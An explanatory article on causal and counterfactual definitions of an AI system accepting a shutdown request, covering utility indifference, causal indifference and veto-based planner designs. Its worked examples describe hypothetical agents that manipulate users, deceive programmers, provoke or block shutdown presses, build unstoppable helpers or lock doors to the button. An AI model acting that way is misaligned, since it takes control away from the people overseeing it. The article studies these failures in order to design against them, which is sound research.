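# Causal and Counterfactual Definitions of Obeying a Shutdown Instruction

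## How is a shutdown instruction written as a causal model?

A shutdown instruction is a person's request that an AI system stop running. An off-switch is enough for most machines, but AI safety researchers study systems that pursue a goal, can foresee the request and can do something about it. Some of them describe this case with causal models, which statisticians use to separate cause from correlation, and then define in the same terms what counts as accepting shutdown properly.

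Take a chatbot that its developers have trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use it as their running example. Some users gain from the conversation and others would be better off without it. The chatbot can shape the conversation so that a user who ought to leave never asks it to stop. It can also receive the request and carry on regardless, say by opening a new chat window. The user is in control only if it does neither. (The person whose instruction the system ought to obey is the *principal*, in this case the user. The formal papers say "the human".)

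### Why a system might interfere with the request

The chatbot accrues conversation time only while it runs, so if it picks its actions by how much conversation time they produce, it will rank "still running" above "stopped", even without a fear of death. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which builds on earlier work by Stephen Omohundro, argues that a system with almost any goal achieves more of it by continuing to operate, and so has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown.

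An obvious fix is to reward the system for shutting down, but the size of the reward then matters a great deal. In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press the button, the agent's score depends on its ordinary goal. If they press it and the agent shuts down, the agent receives a fixed reward.

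Some invented numbers show what goes wrong. Suppose an honest first action is worth 10 if nobody presses, and leaves a 50% chance of a press. A deceptive action is worth only 9, but cuts the chance of a press to 10%. With a shutdown reward of 0, honesty has an expected value of 5 and deception 8.1, so the agent gives up some of its own goal in order to mislead the programmers. Deception stops paying once the reward passes 7.75. (The general threshold is v − pχ/δ, where v is the value of the deceptive action if nobody presses, χ is what it costs compared with honesty, p is the chance of no press under honesty, and δ is the extra chance of no press that the deception buys.)

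A very high reward can give the agent a reason to cause the press. Suppose it also has a provocative action, worth 9 as well, that raises the chance of a press to 90%. Once the reward passes 10.25, the agent does better by provoking a press than by being honest. Soares and colleagues prove that where such actions exist, a low enough reward makes it worth preventing the press, and a high enough one makes it worth causing it. They add that, when the reward is high, an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that the programmers press it. The indifference methods in the next section roughly begin by aiming for the range between these two cases.

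Penalties for bad behaviour look to them like a poor substitute. If a system still gains by misleading its programmers, and pays a fine for "deception" as the code defines it, then it has a reason to search for ways of misleading them that the definition misses. They would prefer a system that never had the incentive. Their word for the target is *corrigible*, which describes an agent that tolerates or assists outside correction, and they list four things it must do at a minimum:

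1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least lets the programmers know.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any agent it creates must therefore be corrigible too.

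The list is in ordinary language, so two reasonable people could disagree about whether a given system meets it. For example, every conversation changes what people do, so it is unclear which ones count as manipulation. A precise answer requires a precise account of influence, which causal models can provide.

### Variables, functions and noise

The claim that a chatbot influenced a request is a causal one. A tutorial by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, uses the working definition that one event causes another if changing the first from outside would also change the second. A *structural causal model*, a formalism that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, makes it possible to calculate such effects. Each variable in the model has a function that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for whatever the model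 leaves out. The noise terms contain all the randomness, so once their values are fixed, the functions determine everything else.

Carey (2024) illustrates the idea with a lawn in his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. A sprinkler is on with probability one half. The grass is healthy 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on and 10% of the time when it is off. One set of functions that produces these probabilities has two types of lawn. Nine in ten lawns are healthy exactly when the sprinkler is on, and the rest are healthy exactly when it is off. The noise term for the grass determines the lawn's type.

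Now suppose you see that the grass is healthy. The grass is healthy 50% of the time, and it is healthy with the sprinkler on 45% of the time, so the probability that the sprinkler is on is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. This is called *conditioning* because you consider only the cases that meet a condition, here that the grass is healthy, and so learn about what caused it to be healthy.

Suppose instead that you lay fresh healthy turf yourself. The chance that the sprinkler is on stays at 0.5, because laying turf doesn't affect the sprinkler. This is an *intervention*, written do(grass = healthy). Formally, it replaces the function that computes the state of the grass with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged. But the grass is healthy with probability 0.9 whether you see the sprinkler on or switch it on, because nothing in this model affects both the sprinkler and the grass.

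When a user asks a chatbot to stop, the request is evidence about its causes, such as what the user values and what the chatbot has been saying. It is no evidence about those causes if someone sets it from outside the causal model. Much of the work in this field depends on which of these two cases an agent assumes when it plans.

There is a further kind of question that structural models can answer. The grass is healthy; would it still have been healthy with the sprinkler off? One answers it in three steps:

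- Use the observation to update the noise. Given healthy grass, there is a 90% chance that the sprinkler was on over an ordinary lawn, and a 10% chance that it was off over the contrary type.
- Intervene, by setting the sprinkler to off.
- Recompute the grass from the updated noise. Only the contrary lawn is healthy now, so the probability is 0.1.

The result is a *counterfactual*, usually written with the intervention as a subscript. For example, U with the subscript S=0 is the value U would take if S were set to 0.

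Experimental frequencies alone cannot settle a counterfactual. Carey points out that two models can give the same results for every possible intervention but different answers to a counterfactual question. For example, consider a different population of lawns, in which 80% are healthy only if the sprinkler is on, 10% are always healthy and 10% are always dead. Any experiment with the sprinkler gives the same 90% and 10% as before, but the probability that a healthy lawn would have survived without water is 0.2, twice the earlier figure. Critics object to such queries because they combine two incompatible settings of the same sprinkler, which no experiment can observe at once.

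### Adding an agent

So far, a coin flip has determined whether the sprinkler is on. To model an agent, we remove the sprinkler's function, which makes the sprinkler a *decision* variable. We also add a *utility* variable that measures how good the result is, with 1 for healthy grass and 0 otherwise. The agent supplies the missing function, called a *policy*, which takes whatever the agent can observe at that point and returns an action. The policy "always on" has an expected utility of 0.9. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total of the agent's utility variables.

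Carey and Everitt call a model with such gaps a structural causal influence model. For simplicity, they assume that each variable has finitely many values, the noise terms are independent, there are no causal loops, and policies don't randomise. Once a policy fills the gaps, the result is an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and counterfactuals have the same meaning as before. For example, one can ask what would have happened to this user, under this policy, if the request had been different.

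A *causal influence diagram* shows such a model as a graph, with decisions as rectangles and utilities as octagons or diamonds. An arrow into an ordinary variable marks a direct cause, whereas an arrow into a decision marks something the agent can observe when it decides, which it may or may not use, depending on its policy.

An intervention can also replace a variable's function with another function instead of a constant. For example, one could swap the coin for a timer or a rain sensor, as long as the new function doesn't take the variable's own effects as inputs. This more general form is useful for representing a principal who changes their mind. One replaces the functions for the principal's utility and for how the principal responds, leaves the agent's policy unchanged, and checks whether the agent still does what the principal wants.

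### The shutdown problem

With these parts in hand, the definition is short. For Carey and Everitt, a *shutdown problem* is a structural causal influence model with one agent and two decisions that contains the path

D1 ⇢ H ⇢ D2 ⇢ S ⇢ U

in which

- D1 is an early decision by the AI system,
- H is the human's request, with H = 0 for "shut down",
- D2 is a later decision by the system,
- S records whether the system and any subagents have shut down, with S = 0 for shutdown, and
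- U is the human's utility, a real number.

A *subagent* is another system that the agent has created or delegated to. The dashed arrows stand for chains of causation that may run through other variables. A particular problem can have more variables and arrows than these. For example, the early decision might affect the human's utility directly as well as through the request.

U measures how the human fares. In the sprinkler model the agent maximised the utility variable, but a chatbot trained for conversation time maximises something other than U. Carey and Everitt call a policy *beneficial* if the expected value of U is at least zero, where zero is whatever level one regards as neutral. The model of Soares and colleagues has nearly the same sequence (an action, a button press, another action), but it contains only the agent's utility function and the programmers' flawed first attempt at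 writing down their goals, with no variable for what is actually good for the programmers.

The model separates the decision to shut down, D2, from the shutdown itself, S, because either can happen without the other. In one case, the system used D1 to set up subagents that nobody controls. When the request arrives, the system decides to stop and its own process ends, but the subagents keep working, so S is still 1. In the other case, the request acts directly on the machine, as when someone pulls the plug on a robot. S is then 0 even if the robot decided to continue. A model with a single variable for both would represent the first system as safely off.

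The model requires someone to define S. This is easy for a program on one computer but much harder for a system that has delegated its work to others, and the diagram doesn't show how to define S in that case.

H is an ordinary variable with its own function, which the definition does not restrict. The human may be well informed, tired, deceived, or pressing stop out of habit. In the earlier off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human must be rational, or at least "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that they make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. An agent in that game can therefore treat the request as good evidence about what the human wants. Carey and Everitt do not assume rationality, so they need a separate condition, vigilance, which requires the human to ask for shutdown at the right time. Their other two conditions, obedience and caution, apply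 to the agent.

A fixed function for H can depend on anything the human sees, including the effects of D1, but it doesn't change when the agent adopts a different policy. Real people sometimes do change in that way. For example, they hear that a product has become pushier and start to treat it differently before they have interacted with it. Carey acknowledges in his thesis that if another party observes an agent's policy and responds strategically, the two policies can affect each other along paths that the single-agent diagram doesn't show. For a user who reacts to what is on the screen, the simpler model seems good enough.

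The model represents only one moment at which the system can shut down, but a request to stop rarely involves just one. To apply the model to a long interaction, we can choose a moment t, let D2 be the decision at t, and let D1 be every decision before it. A conversation then contains many shutdown problems, one for each moment at which the system could shut down. At turn 900, for example, D1 includes whatever the chatbot did in turn 3. Carey and Everitt expect that solving this restricted case is probably key to solving the general one, which involves many kinds of correction over many steps. Their reason is partly that a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction, but they don't prove that the general case depends on this one.

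The framework relies heavily on one counterfactual, U with S set to 0, which is how the human would have fared if the system had shut down. To judge whether a request was warranted, one compares the expected value of U with the expected value of this counterfactual, given what the human knew when deciding whether to ask. The objection that counterfactuals are untestable is weak here. The human has this information before the shutdown, so setting S to 0 can't change it. An experimenter could therefore, in principle, estimate the counterfactual's expected value by shutting the system down in a random half of cases and measuring how people with that information fared.

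### The chatbot in numbers

Carey and Everitt give their chatbot a very small set of functions, in which every variable except U is either 0 or 1.

- L, the user's latent values, is 1 if the conversation is good for the user and 0 if it is bad. Each has probability one half.
- M is the chatbot's first decision, with 1 for "manipulate". It plays the part of D1.
- H = M ⊕ L is the request. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.
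- O is the chatbot's second decision, in the part of D2, with 0 for "stop". The chatbot sees H before it chooses.
- S = O, so the chatbot's decision settles whether it shuts down. This example has no subagents and no plug.
- U = S(2L − 1) is the user's utility.

If the chatbot doesn't manipulate the user (M = 0), then H = L, and the user asks it to stop exactly when the conversation is bad for them. If it does (M = 1), the user asks it to stop exactly when the conversation is good for them. U, the conversation's value to the user, is 1 if the conversation continues and benefits the user, −1 if it continues and doesn't, and 0 if it stops.

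A policy that neither manipulates nor disobeys has M = 0 and O = H. Half the time, L = 1, so H, O and S are all 1 and U = 1 × (2 − 1) = 1. The other half, L = 0, so H, O, S and U are all 0. The expected utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, so the policy is beneficial. For comparison, a chatbot that always stops gives the user a utility of 0.

The same arithmetic for other policies gives this:

| Policy | Chance that the chat continues | User's expected utility |
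|---|---|---|
| Don't manipulate, obey | ½ | ½ |
| Manipulate, obey | ½ | −½ |
| Ignore the request and carry on | 1 | 0 |
| Manipulate, do the opposite of the request | ½ | ½ |

In the last row, the chatbot reverses the request and then does the opposite of what it receives, so every user gets the right result. Users do exactly as well as under the honest policy, even though they have no control over anything. Expected utility alone therefore can't distinguish the two policies.

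The functions capture the harm that manipulation does to a user whose instructions the chatbot follows, but not the chatbot's motive for manipulating. The developers trained the chatbot for conversation time, and it gets the most by ignoring the request. Manipulation doesn't increase that time, because for every user whose "stop" becomes "continue" there is another whose "continue" becomes "stop". Changing the function for H so that a manipulated user always says "continue" adds the motive. A chatbot that manipulates users and then obeys them to the letter now keeps everyone talking, and the user's expected utility falls from ½ to 0.

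The original functions also show the difference between observing a request and setting one. For the chatbot that doesn't manipulate users but carries on whatever they ask, the expected utility conditional on H = 0 is −1, because the users who ask it to stop are exactly those with L = 0. The intervention do(H = 0) is like someone else typing "stop" into every chat. It removes the link from L to H, so half of the users with H = 0 are now people who were enjoying the chat, and the expected utility is 0, even though the chatbot behaves the same way in both cases.

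## What changes when an agent plans as if it could not influence the request?

A chatbot that is rewarded for conversation time, and stops whenever a user asks it to, gets more reward when fewer users ask, so it has an incentive to discourage them from asking. One way to remove this incentive is to have the agent score its plans as if its actions could not affect whether the request arrives. The chatbot could still talk users out of leaving, but it would gain nothing by doing so. An agent can plan this way by either conditioning on the request or intervening on it, and the two methods lead to quite different behaviour.

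### The incentive and its graphical test

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the motive to influence a variable X as an *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has this incentive if, for every optimal policy, there is some other action d such that expected utility would change if X took the value X_d it would have had under d, while everything else still responded to the action the agent actually chose. In symbols, E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U] given what the agent observes.

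The definition covers a single decision, so we apply it to the chatbot's first decision and assume that the chatbot obeys the later request. Its utility is 1 if the chat continues and 0 if it stops. In the version where a manipulated user always says "continue", the best first move is to manipulate. Every chat then continues, so the expected utility is 1. If the chatbot still manipulates but each user makes the request they would have made without manipulation, half of them ask to stop and the expected utility falls to ½. The chatbot therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the request. In the original version, where manipulation reverses every request, the expected utility is ½ in both cases, so the chatbot has no such incentive.

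The diagram alone is often enough to rule out the incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that a single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. "Admits" means that at least one set of functions on that diagram produces the incentive, so without such a path, no choice of functions can produce it. When the path exists, the incentive depends on the functions, which is why only one of the two chatbots has it even though they share a diagram.

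This claim concerns which policies are optimal and doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes it from claims about intention, which concern an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, although the graphical tests for the two are the same.

In the shutdown problem, the agent's early decision D1 affects the request H, which affects the later decision D2, the shutdown S and finally the reward. The indifference methods cut this path between D1 and H, because cutting it after H would leave the agent no reason to respond to a request. In Carey and Everitt's diagram of the result, an imagined request h′ has no arrows into it, and the later decision, the shutdown and the reward all follow from h′. D1 still affects the real request, but no reward depends on that request. The cut therefore exists only in the model that the agent uses to score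 its policies.

### Utility indifference

The older method starts from a scene in Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), in which someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI can still misbehave, but it must first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion. Arbital's *Utility indifference* gives more general aims for a switch. The AI should want to keep the switch and its effect, but should want neither to prevent a press nor to cause one.

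The method uses two reward functions, R_N for the agent's normal task and R_S for shutting down properly. If no request comes (H = 1), the agent receives R_N. If one comes (H = 0), it receives R_S plus a compensation f, where

f = E[R_N | H=1] − E[R_S | H=0].

The designer works out f separately for each possible first decision. The effect on the agent's planning follows in three steps:

1. If no request comes, the agent expects E[R_N | H=1].
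2. If a request comes, it expects E[R_S | H=0] + f. The R_S terms cancel and leave E[R_N | H=1] again.
3. The overall expectation is an average of two equal numbers, so it is E[R_N | H=1] however likely the request is.

At D1, the agent maximises E[R_N | H=1]. It behaves like an agent that cares only about its normal task and is certain that nobody will ask it to stop. At D2, the compensation no longer depends on anything the agent can do, so an agent that has received a request maximises R_S and shuts down if it can. Because this response depends only on R_S, one can work it out before f, so the definition of f isn't circular.

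With the compensation, the honest, deceptive and provocative actions in the earlier example score 10, 9 and 9, so the agent chooses honesty however likely a press is. A fixed shutdown reward between 7.75 and 10.25 would have led to the same choice. But Soares and colleagues point out that a fixed reward soon becomes wrong. If the agent wins the lottery, continuing becomes worth more than the reward, and the agent has a reason to prevent a press. If its prospects collapse, it has a reason to cause one. The compensation avoids this problem because it changes with the agent's prospects.

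Carey and Everitt print this method as an algorithm, and its last line contains what must be a misprint. When the human asks for a stop, the line sets the reward to R_N + f instead of R_S + f. An agent following the line as printed would keep maximising R_N after a request. Its expected reward would also contain the term P(H=0) × (E[R_N | H=0] − E[R_S | H=0]), so it would again depend on the probability of a request. The corresponding formula in Soares and colleagues has R_S, as does the line of Carey and Everitt's algorithm that selects the later decision.

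### Conditioning lets the agent manage the news

Suppose an agent can choose a safe plan that yields a reward of 6, or a risky plan that yields 10 or 0 with equal probability. The person in charge asks the agent to stop exactly when the risky plan is failing. Any requests to stop under the safe plan are unrelated to how well that plan is going.

An agent that conditions on H = 1 considers only the cases in which no request comes. The risky plan works in exactly those cases, so it scores 10 and beats the safe plan. The compensation has the same effect in the other half of the cases, because when the plan fails and the person intervenes, the agent receives as much as if the plan had succeeded.

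If the agent instead intervenes with do(H=1), the person says nothing even when the plan is failing. The risky plan then always runs to the end, and its expected score is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so the agent picks the safe plan.

Soares and colleagues describe a case where the agent sets up this connection itself. The agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, or it can build a small arm that presses the agent's shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Watching scores 5. Building the arm scores 10, because the button then stays up only if the coin lands heads. They compare this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would be evidence for, and which the philosopher David Lewis criticised as "an irrational policy of managing the news".

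The example with the coin and the arm is fairly harmless, but the same reasoning applies to outcomes that are arbitrarily unlikely. The agent could take a long-shot gamble and have itself shut down unless the best outcome occurs. An agent that can't reach its own button could again do harm to get it pressed, in this case whenever an outcome disappoints it. And if people tend to shut the agent down after news it considers very good, it has a reason to change those people.

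Utility indifference removes the instrumental control incentive on the instruction only where conditioning and intervening give the same answer. Carey and Everitt write that indifference methods remove this incentive, and they draw utility indifference with the same cut as the causal method. The agent that builds the arm is a counterexample. Its expected reward is 10, because it gets 10 on heads and, after compensation, 10 on tails. If the button behaved as it would have without the arm, it would stay up, the agent would get nothing on tails, and its expected reward would be 5. Because the two expected rewards differ, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the button by definition. Utility indifference removes the agent's reason to change how often a request comes, but the agent can still have a strong reason to change when it comes.

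Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning in place of conditional reasoning might repair this, and left the details to others.

### Causal indifference

Carey and Everitt credit the repair to Jessica Taylor, who in 2016 described it in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. In their version, the agent picks the policy that maximises

E[R_N | do(H=1)] + E[R_S | do(H=0)].

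Each policy gets one score for how well it does its normal task when someone outside the model sets the request to "continue", and another for how well it shuts down when someone sets it to "stop". In each case, H has the same value whatever the agent did at D1. Replacing it with the value it would have had under another action therefore changes nothing, so the instrumental control incentive is zero by definition. The arm doesn't help this agent, because the coin lands tails half the time with or without it.

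Taylor describes a physical set-up that would have the same effect. A roll of an unseen die determines how the button behaves. With a tiny probability ε, a hidden mechanism stops the button from going down, and with the same probability, another pushes it down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent can see whether the button is down but can't see the die, and it earns reward only when one of the mechanisms is active. Pushing or guarding the button is then pointless, because force on the button makes no difference when a mechanism is active. Before the time of the press, such an agent gathers resources that would be useful either way and puts off important decisions until it has seen the button.

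Unlike utility indifference, the second half of the formula gives the agent a reason to prepare for a stop. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent can build a helper that nobody can switch off, and that doing so raises R_N from 10 to 11. Let R_S be 0 if everything shuts down and −100 if anything keeps running.

- Under causal indifference, the agent scores 10 + 0 = 10 without the helper and 11 − 100 = −89 with it. It doesn't build the helper.
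- Under utility indifference, it compares 10 with 11 and builds the helper. The penalty doesn't deter it, because the compensation grows to match. Without the helper f is 10; with it, f is 11 + 100 = 111. On a stop, the agent loses 100 and receives 111.

Soares and colleagues prove the general version. A utility-indifferent agent will take any gain on its normal task, however small, over any loss in its ability to shut down, however large. Their example is a construction project whose heavy machinery runs on software that the agent writes. If it costs anything at all to make the machines obey a shutdown command, even a little computing time, the agent won't do it. They regard this as harder to fix than the news management, because an agent that acts exactly like an R_N maximiser before any request is bound to behave this way. (They add that Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids this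 failure, though it still has the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.)

How much a causally indifferent agent will give up to stay stoppable depends on the weights given to the normal task and the shutdown task. With equal weights, the agent refuses the helper whenever the penalty exceeds 1. Taylor's formula gives the normal task a weight of q and the shutdown task a weight of 1 − q. With a penalty of 100, the agent accepts the helper once q is above 100/101, or about 0.99. As q approaches 1, the agent prepares less and less for a stop, and Taylor describes that limit as a variant of utility indifference. The designer has to choose both q and the size of the penalty.

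Intervening also has a drawback, because the agent plans as if the button's state were unrelated to whether anyone wanted to press it. It therefore ignores what a request reveals about its own mistakes, and it also accepts bad bets. Suppose a bystander offers two to one that the button will end up in the position its operator *didn't* want. With equal weights, the agent puts the chance of this at one half, however likely the operator is to press, because in the cases that affect its decision a hidden mechanism sets the button without regard to the operator. The agent expects to profit from the bet, but it loses nearly every time because the button usually ends up where the operator wanted it.

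### Where to make the cut

So far H has stood for "the request", but a request has several stages. A person decides that the agent should stop and presses a button, a wire carries the signal, and the agent receives it. An intervention can replace any one of these stages, and the agent's behaviour depends on which one it replaces.

Suppose the agent could strip the copper out of the wire and gain 1 on its normal task. The penalty for failing to stop is still 100.

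If the intervention sets the signal that the agent receives, whether the wire works has no effect on either half of the score. In the "stop" half, the agent receives the signal and shuts down even if it has stripped the wire. Stripping the wire for its copper scores 11 + 0 and leaving it alone scores 10 + 0, so the agent strips it. It does this because a working wire adds nothing to its score, not because it is averse to being shut down.

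If the intervention sets the person's decision, the signal still has to travel down the real wire. If the wire is gone and the person decides to stop the agent, no signal arrives and the agent carries on, scoring 11 − 100 = −89. The agent therefore now leaves the wire alone, and would give up some of its score to repair it if it broke. This comes close to the third requirement for corrigibility, that the agent tends to repair safety measures. But it also requires the agent to score the case in which the person decides to stop it. A utility-indifferent agent considers only the case in which no request comes, so it has no reason to preserve equipment that matters only during a shutdown, whichever variable the intervention sets.

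In general, the agent has a reason to maintain whatever lies between the cut and the shutdown, but not what comes before the cut. Taylor's hidden mechanisms act on the button, so her agent would maintain the wire but be indifferent to a locked door that kept people away from the button.

Cutting the causal link at the button also leaves the person's wishes unchanged, which leads to the more worrying of the two problems in Taylor's title. In the "continue" half of the score, a hidden mechanism keeps the button unpressed. Sometimes people try to press it, find that it doesn't work, and try to stop the agent by other means (bombs, in Taylor's example). That would reduce R_N, so the agent prefers policies under which people don't resist after the button fails, including policies of psychologically manipulating them. Telling people not to use bombs if the button fails would remove the problem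 in theory, but Taylor considers that brittle and unrealistic.

Moving the cut back to the person's decision should help here, since someone who has decided to let the agent continue has no reason to use a bomb. But this move is open to a different objection, raised in the discussion of *Stop button towards a causal solution*. In an imagined case, an AI locks the doors to its shutdown button and tells the people outside that their wish to press it has ordinary causes. The AI cares only about wishes that arise by outside intervention, and it sees no evidence of such an intervention.

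The objection applies if the agent can tell an artificially set wish from one with ordinary causes. Taylor's set-up prevents this by hiding the die. In the formula with do(H=0), the intervention leaves everything before the decision unchanged, so every situation in which a person would ask for a stop also occurs in the half of the score where the intervention sets the request to "stop". A policy that shuts down in all these situations also shuts down when the request has ordinary causes. But an agent that could recognise the intervention could shut down only in response to it and ignore ordinary requests.

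Even a cut this far back comes after whatever shaped the person's decision, including what they knew and whether the agent misled them, so neither placement rewards the agent for keeping them well informed.

### Path-specific objectives

Cutting one path and leaving the others is useful for more than shutdown. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. One of its examples is a person's political beliefs. It would be difficult, and perhaps wrong, to specify which beliefs a recommendation system should produce, but it may be easier to make sure the system gains nothing by changing them.

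The designer first chooses a default action and works out what value the delicate variable would take under it. The agent then scores each candidate action by the reward it would bring if the delicate variable kept that value while everything else responded to the candidate. Because the delicate variable no longer depends on the action being scored, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it by the graphical test. With the request as the delicate variable, the agent would score each early decision against the request that the default decision would have produced. Causal indifference uses the constants 0 and 1 instead, and Carey and Everitt class it as a special case of this method.

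In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary reward maximiser does so and collects 10. An agent that plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does takes the long route, because its model predicts no benefit from pushing. But if the person has ended up in the river for some other reason, the agent observes this and takes the short route. The experiment tested this by making the agent act at random a tenth of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. Similarly, an agent that is indifferent to a shutdown request in this way doesn't try to cause or prevent the request, but responds to the one it actually receives.

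Farquhar and colleagues would ideally set the default by simulating what happens under a trusted policy. If that isn't possible, the designer can assume a rule for how the variable changes on its own, or hold it at its present value. In each case, the default must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

The score can also be impossible to measure, because it combines the effects of one action with the value that a variable would have had under another. Farquhar and colleagues note that for effects spanning more than one time step, experiments can't identify these quantities without further assumptions, which are easiest to justify in a simulator. The quantities used in causal indifference are easier to measure, since an experimenter can estimate E[R_N | do(H=1)] by sending the "continue" signal and observing what happens.

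Removing the incentive doesn't protect the delicate variable from side effects. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. Their method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. But preferences still drifted, even when the system recommended articles at random. The method is safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. A single example can disprove stability, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove it.

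### Events that the agent can't rig

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, reach a similar conclusion without causal diagrams. They ask when it is safe to let an agent's reward depend on an event. An event is *unriggable* if, after any history of observations and actions, its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on. Stop requests usually don't meet this condition, unlike a fair coin toss that the agent can't influence.

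In one example, a robot hands out "18 and over" wristbands at the door of a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. It loses 1 for each wristband mistake that a human catches, and 1 each time it asks for identification. It earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. A guest's appearance correctly indicates whether they are old enough two times in three, and humans check one guest in a hundred. The robot expects about 0.50 per guest if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody. It therefore gives everybody a wristband, because its bar income depends on who has one and it can control that.

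One solution is to replace the event with a hypothetical one. The bar reward could depend on whether the guest *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. The robot can't rig that, because it depends only on the guest's age. But this solution is a poor fit for a shutdown button, because the agent would respond to what people would have done under some other policy, and pressing the real button might have no effect.

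The *causal counterfactual* keeps the real event in charge. Call the event X (say, the button is down), and suppose the agent should maximise R1 if X happens and R0 if it doesn't. The designer looks for two further events, Y1 and Y0, and pays R1 when Y1 happens and R0 when Y0 happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke set these conditions:

- Y1 and Y0 are both unriggable.
- After any history, Y1 is no more probable than X, even under the policy that makes X least likely. The same holds for Y0 and the absence of X.
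- Y1 is statistically independent of R1, and Y0 of R0.
- After any history, at least one of Y1 and Y0 is still possible.

The agent provably maximises R1 when X is certain whatever it does, and R0 when the absence of X is certain. In the first case, Y0 has probability zero by the second condition, so only the R1 part of the reward remains. By independence, the expected value of that part is the probability of Y1 times the expected value of R1. The agent can't change the probability of Y1, which is nonzero by the last condition, so it can only increase its expected reward by increasing the expected value of R1.

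Taylor's die example fits this pattern, with Y1 as "a hidden mechanism pushed the button down" and Y0 as "a hidden mechanism held it up". In the concert example, the rare human checks play the role of the hidden mechanism. Y0 is "a human checked this guest, who has a valid ID", and Y1 is "a human checked this guest, who doesn't have a valid ID". The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are old enough.

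The method breaks if these conditions fail. If the agent could tell that neither Y1 nor Y0 had happened, its reward would be zero whatever it did, so it would have no reason to obey the button or do anything else. Without independence, it could raise its expected reward by making good results coincide with Y1, the same trick as with the arm. Independence is a demanding assumption for an agent that acts in the same world as the people who might press the button.

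## Which agent designs build this assumption into planning?

Causal indifference adds two scores, one with the request set to "continue" and one with it set to "stop". Four later designs also make an agent plan as if it couldn't influence the request. They differ in what they hold fixed and in how the agent then chooses an action.

### Two planners with a veto

In 2024 John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed giving the two scores to separate parts of one agent and making the parts bargain. They call the parts subagents, but "planners" is less confusing because "subagents" can also mean systems that the agent creates. The task planner maximises R_N, the reward for normal work, under do(button unpressed). The shutdown planner maximises R_S, the reward for shutting down properly, under do(button pressed). At each step the two must agree on an action. If either vetoes, the agent takes a default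 action, such as doing nothing.

The simplest version follows the sequence of the shutdown problem, with one chance to press the button between two actions. Here are some invented scores for the first action:

| First action | Task planner (button unpressed) | Shutdown planner (button pressed) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (the default) | 0 | 0 |
| Build a factory that stops on command | 10 | 2 |
| Build it, and talk the operator out of pressing | 9 | 2 |
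| Build a factory that nobody can stop | 11 | −100 |

(The shutdown planner gets 2 from the ordinary factory because the building work includes safety equipment that makes a later stop cleaner.)

The task planner ranks the unstoppable factory highest, but the shutdown planner vetoes it because it would get −100 from that plan and 0 from the default. Talking to the operator takes time, which lowers the task planner's score by 1, and it benefits neither planner because each one plans as if the state of the button were already settled. Both planners score higher with the ordinary factory than with the default, so the agent builds the ordinary factory without talking to the operator.

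At the second step the planners have opposite preferences, and a veto would only produce the default again. Wentworth and Lorell expect them to have resolved this conflict in advance with a bet. The task planner agrees to follow the shutdown planner's preferences if the button is pressed, and the shutdown planner agrees to follow the task planner's if it is not. Each plans as if it were certain to win, so neither expects to give anything up. If somebody then presses the button, the agent follows the shutdown planner's preferences and shuts down.

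The veto matters when the designer cares mostly about the normal task. With these numbers, a causally indifferent agent builds the unstoppable factory once the weight on R_N exceeds 102/103. The shutdown planner vetoes that factory whatever the weights. But it has no reason to veto a plan that scores slightly above the default, so the agent might still build a factory that stops slowly and badly if the task planner has most of the bargaining power. Wentworth and Lorell would probably give the task planner that much power, since they want to see what the agent does when it mainly pursues its task.

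They are least confident that the agent won't manipulate the button. A commenter offered what looked like a counterexample. Someone has entered the agent in a lottery, and a win would bring it many paperclips and also control of its own button. Take three equally likely cases:

- The agent loses and people press the button. Both planners get 0.
- The agent loses and people don't press it. Both get 0.
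- The agent wins and decides for itself whether the button goes down. The task planner gets 6 and the shutdown planner gets −6.

Suppose the planners condition on the button. If the agent presses it after a win, the task planner averages over the second case alone and expects 0, while the shutdown planner averages over the first and third and expects −3. If the agent leaves it unpressed, the task planner expects 3 and the shutdown planner expects 0. Both therefore favour a plan to leave the button unpressed after a win. This is the news management described in the previous section, but here both planners favour it.

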